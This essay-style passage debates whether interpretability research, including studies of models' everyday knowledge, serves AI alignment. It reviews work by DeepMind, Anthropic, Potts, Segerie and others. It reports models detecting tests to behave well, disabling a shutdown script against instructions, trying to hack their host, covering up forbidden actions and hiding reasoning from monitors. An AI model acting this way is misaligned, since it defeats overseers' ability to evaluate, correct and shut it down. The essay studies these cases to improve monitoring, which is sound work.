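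A model's behaviour can mislead researchers when the model recognises a test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. This was only because the model had become better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the hidden states. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The direction might also have contained something that caused the misbehaviour, which Google DeepMind considers unlikely but worth checking.

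A model has no similar reason to hide what it takes a cup to be, so testers can usually ask it directly. But they can't ask about every case. A model could judge ordinary mugs exactly as people do and still pour coffee into a mug with no bottom. Testers can write unusual cases, such as the car wash items, but they will miss the ones they don't think of.

Looking inside a model doesn't fully avoid this problem, because researchers also label neurons and features by the inputs they happen to examine. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a neuron in BERT whose most activating sentences shared a clear pattern, which vanished when researchers used a different collection of text.

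Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because more varied tests of behaviour might find the difference sooner and with less effort. The argument needs a further premise, that hidden states reveal some differences that such tests miss. *Is This Just Fantasy?* provides some support, because its difference vectors separated modal categories on items where sentence probabilities failed. But the study compared the vectors with probabilities, not with the answers a capable model gives when asked directly.

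### The general case for looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), argues that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody understands how the models work. Developers set the conditions under which a model learns but don't design the mechanisms that result, so they can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. They can discover *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Amodei compares talking to a model to test it for deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable.

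Amodei wants a kind of brain scan for models that would have a high chance of finding many flaws, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected interpretability research to produce one within 5 to 10 years, and announced that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would leave too little time to develop the scan.

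The evidence Amodei gives is encouraging but limited. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some making good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the list covers at most about 3%.

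His point about opacity applies equally to commonsense knowledge, since nobody programs in the fact that ice cools a drink. The proposed scan for deceit or power-seeking is less relevant, because it doesn't require a list of everything the model has learned about ice.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the linguist Potts (2025) responds to several common doubts about the field, including the view that the best models will always be too complex to explain. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. Researchers can indeed record every hidden state and repeat an experiment exactly. But having built the system helps less than Potts suggests, because people designed the training process and not the mechanisms it produced.

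Others see AI as a branch of engineering that can advance by trial and error. Potts compares this to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. He also rejects the claim that interpretability has improved nothing. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image classifiers to find a better classifier. Later, the discovery of *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, led to better designs for another type of language model. These are real improvements, but Potts also counts informal studies of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. By that standard, almost any careful engineering would count, which makes the sceptics' claim false by definition.

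Potts concedes most on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, research on the model's internals didn't help anyone foresee or fix the problem. So in August 2025, Potts had no success story to offer. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial tests of behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

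The work on Sonnet 4.5 comes close to the missing success story, because an intervention on hidden states exposed the failure of a standard behavioural test. But the intervention needed only one direction in those states, not a detailed account of how the model works.

### Whether the danger lies in what a model wants

The most direct objection to treating research on commonsense knowledge as alignment work is that the danger comes from what a model aims at, not from what it knows about the everyday world. Suppose two models know exactly the same things about fire, but one uses this knowledge to warn people and the other to burn down a house. A probe for that knowledge would give the same reading in both.

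Segerie also questions the plan to list a model's features and check each one for danger, because a feature for guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one good at spotting dangerous guns. Harmful abilities also combine many harmless parts. For example, a model's awareness of its own situation probably includes the date, its location and its users' needs, and removing those would make it less useful.

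The reply is that a model's aims are hard to separate from its knowledge, because a model that aims to keep people safe will act on its own understanding of "people" and "safe". Knowledge can also keep a model from taking risky actions. *The Story So Far* (2026), an overview of methods for reading models' internals, describes how Anthropic investigated its Claude Mythos model, which had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Researchers found sparse autoencoder features for security risks and unsafe code that were active in these cases. When they suppressed the features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that an action was too risky.

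This example shows why researchers should find out how a model uses a concept before they remove it. The example is a weaker reason to study what models know about cups and gravity, because the concept in it was security risk. If a robot causes an accident because it doesn't know that a pan stays hot after cooking, the obvious remedy is better training.

Everyday knowledge matters more for detecting lies, because a lie differs from a mistake in what the speaker believes. If a model says that a scalding drink is safe for a child, a monitor must find out whether the model represents the drink as hot to tell whether it is lying. The monitor must also distinguish, as Chalmers does, between a concept that is merely active and a proposition the model accepts. So research on how models represent everyday facts could help with alignment, but a list of the concepts they contain would not be enough.

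### Steering without a full explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that people understand such systems best through large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists can forecast rain without following every molecule. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so a one-paragraph explanation would leave out nearly all of them. If such an explanation were enough, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. Simplified explanations also tend to leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks arise.

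This argument applies especially well to commonsense knowledge. Generalisations about everyday life have many exceptions, such as the Venus flytrap among plants, and no short rule covers everything that can cool a drink. A complete explanation of how a model judges such cases might be almost as long as a list of them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. A 2020 study found that a popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier gave nearly the same results after researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model performed one task, but their account worked less well when they slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That goes too far, because it leaves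 out cases such as the induction heads that Potts cites, and their own alternative also uses models' internals.

That alternative is *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge. The difference vectors for possible and impossible events are patterns of the same kind. Much of the research on commonsense knowledge is therefore closer to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to the one they criticise.

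Other evidence supports the claim that control doesn't require a full explanation. For instance, edits to a model's weights often work in layers where causal tracing found little. But when researchers don't know why a method works, they may also be unable to explain its failures. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares using such methods to fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the fault disappears. Someone who understands why a fix works can better predict which changes will break it.

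Research on plausibility illustrates this risk. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a vector to change whether a model judged statements true, and the vector also changed the model's judgements of logical validity. Someone who used it to correct everyday facts could damage the model's reasoning without noticing. However, finding this side effect required only measuring a second ability and comparing two directions, not a complete account of the network. The example is therefore a good argument for more thorough tests and partial understanding, but not for full reverse-engineering.

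### Whether simpler methods do the job better

In 2023, Segerie argued that almost anything researchers hoped to do with interpretability would probably be easier without it. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he wrote, the company would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting. Much of his case was about the number of people the field attracted, since he worried that they could have worked on something else. At an AI safety training programme that June, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability.

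One later investigation supports him. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems but would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the task or the shutdown took priority. When they stated that the shutdown did, the model always complied, so they never had to examine its hidden states. A later study by another group found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

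Simple methods also work well for some commonsense failures. Changing the instructions was enough to correct most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to the car wash question, although nobody knew how the model represented cars or washing.

But Segerie's argument partly assumed that models would reason in words people could read, and that assumption is now weaker. He thought that the first AI systems able to plan a catastrophe would have to write out some of their reasoning, and that reading it would be far easier than probing hidden states. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor has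 to rely more on its hidden states.

This change matters less for research on everyday knowledge. A model rarely needs to write out that ice cools a drink, so its written reasoning never gave a full picture of that knowledge. Researchers can still test such knowledge by asking the model questions.

### Whether insight makes models more capable

Critics worry that interpretability could make models more capable before people know how to align them. Segerie notes that the discovery of induction heads led to better model designs, and that researchers have made models run faster with a technique much like reading predictions from their middle layers. He expects this to continue because speed is easier to measure than safety.

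Potts cites the same work on induction heads as a success. Both sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether better models are desirable. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast will see the improvement as a drawback.

The rocket comparison also has a weakness. Steering a rocket requires knowing how it responds to thrust, so some knowledge about the engine is also knowledge about steering. Similarly, the same direction in a model's hidden states might help one team monitor the model and another improve it. The important question is which use it helps more, and neither Segerie nor Potts measures this.

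Research on commonsense AI aims to make machines more capable by improving their everyday judgement. But the strongest models already do about as well as people on many text tests of commonsense, and there is little sign that research on hidden states contributed much to that performance. Studies of how language models represent everyday facts therefore probably carry little risk of speeding up capabilities. The risk may be larger for video, where models still do badly and a result such as "the middle layers work best" could directly improve a robot. The same improvement could prevent accidents, so it isn't clear that researchers should avoid making it.

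### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders gave both sides of the dispute something to test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to break any hidden state into parts that people could understand. The team mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed hidden states with a given number of active features. It now regards this as a mistake, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

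The team learned more from practical tasks, one of which was to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Probes that used autoencoder features did worse at this than simple probes that used the hidden states directly. The team had expected the features to generalise better to unfamiliar kinds of message, because a classifier that relies on a few understandable concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. This expectation turned out to be mostly wrong. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. In another study, autoencoder features seemed better at detecting personal information, but they were worse when the text was only in English.

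One possible reason is that an autoencoder discards part of the hidden state. In the earlier example with three features, an autoencoder that represented (3, 4) with feature B alone would reconstruct it as (0, 4). No probe could then recover the first number, even if that number indicated harmful intent. A probe on the original hidden state can use both numbers, and it learns from its training labels which one matters.

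The team gave autoencoders lower priority in March 2025. Like Peng and colleagues, it still considers them useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing a text mentions. When researchers know what to look for, the team recommends building a set of examples instead, which most experiments on possible and impossible events already do.

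### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the same team announced a broader change, replacing its main goal of complete reverse-engineering with what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. The team recommends that each project have a larger safety goal and a *proxy task*, a test on current models that shows whether the work is making progress towards that goal. Researchers should try simple methods first, such as prompting and probes, and develop complicated ones only when these fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have found.

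The team gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that newer models do things that older ones didn't, such as noticing when they are being tested, so researchers can now study safety problems directly. The second was that attempts at full explanation had made disappointing progress. Autoencoders still left large errors, and models increasingly used outside tools and long chains of reasoning, which made their behaviour much harder to trace. Networks can also compensate when a researcher removes a component, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. In experiments on commonsense, for example, an ablation might have a weak effect because other components took over, even if the removed one was important.

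Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already become pessimistic about full explanation. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Google DeepMind is more cautious and calls reverse-engineering one bet among several.

Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* criticised the announcement from opposite directions. A long-standing sceptic of the field said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Another reader objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted in advance how their theories would be useful. The team accepts that this might be true, but thinks researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its results justify. Neither side has strong evidence, because people remember famous breakthroughs more easily than the many projects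 that led nowhere.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging methods by their practical performance will crowd out understanding. If researchers keep only methods that beat simple baselines, they will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The paper adds that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of a hidden state led to a description, and the description may be false. This goes too far, because a description can help an investigator find a problem that other methods then confirm. But the warning about incentives is reasonable, since a probe for harmful intent can score very well without revealing anything about how a model understands harm.

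Leo Gao argues that researchers are still making progress toward fully explaining models. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour in a small language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models that were easier to interpret rather than explaining existing ones. He admits that every current method still scores zero on the strictest available measures, though he takes this to mean that the field has room to improve.

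A reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. The reply is especially convincing for commonsense knowledge, which is a large part of that detail. A person might learn how a model combines "ice" and "drink" to reach a judgement, but nobody could go through every pair of objects the model can combine this way.

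*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) is more optimistic, and argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon. In an early image classifier, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data. If this holds more widely, researchers could label a network's neurons directly, without using an autoencoder to separate the concepts. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and labeling each neuron still wouldn't explain how neurons combine to judge whether an event is possible. But the result is a good reason not to treat Google DeepMind's disappointment as proof that full explanation must fail.

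### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had been the most prominent supporter of full explanation among the large AI companies, but on 3 December 2026 its interpretability team announced a similar shift. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

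One reason to study models' internals is that models increasingly reason without writing it down, which makes monitoring their hidden states more urgent. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. They also want to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment later.

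Researchers have also struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but they have had more success translating hidden states into text. Anthropic now builds some of its monitors for released models on such tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems therefore still looks some way off as 2027 approaches.

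The two companies emphasise different reasons. Google DeepMind stresses that full explanation had been less useful than it hoped, whereas Anthropic puts more weight on the growing need for interpretability in everyday safety work. Both still read models' internals. Google DeepMind recommends probes and steering where they help, and Anthropic is using hidden states for more purposes than before. Their decisions are evidence against making full explanation the main goal, but not for the stronger claim that interpretability distracts from alignment.

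### What the change means for research on everyday knowledge

Anthropic still studies the basic science of how models think and generalise, and Google DeepMind accepts research whose only aim is understanding, provided it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. But many studies of commonsense knowledge would have trouble meeting Google DeepMind's standards. Google DeepMind is wary of research on very small models, such as the smallest GPT-2, because their quirks may not appear in current models. Much of the work on word relations and modal categories uses such small models, at least in part.

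Google DeepMind also wants researchers to test their findings on something other than their own tools. Diera and Scherp's interventions on word relations don't meet this standard because they measured only a probe's output. A test that meets it might use a direction for possibility to predict which impossible plans a model will recommend, then compare those predictions with ones made by asking the model about each plan.

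Everyday knowledge is useful for testing monitors because people usually know the right answer. Researchers seldom know whether a model is being deceptive, so they have few reliable examples for testing a lie detector. They do know that fire won't cool a drink, so the altered-fact test suggested for verbalisers would work for other monitors too. A monitor that can't distinguish what the model treats as true of fire in a story from what is true in the real world is unlikely to do better with hidden plans. These tests wouldn't require a complete account of the model's commonsense knowledge, and they could reveal faults in a monitor before anyone relies on it.
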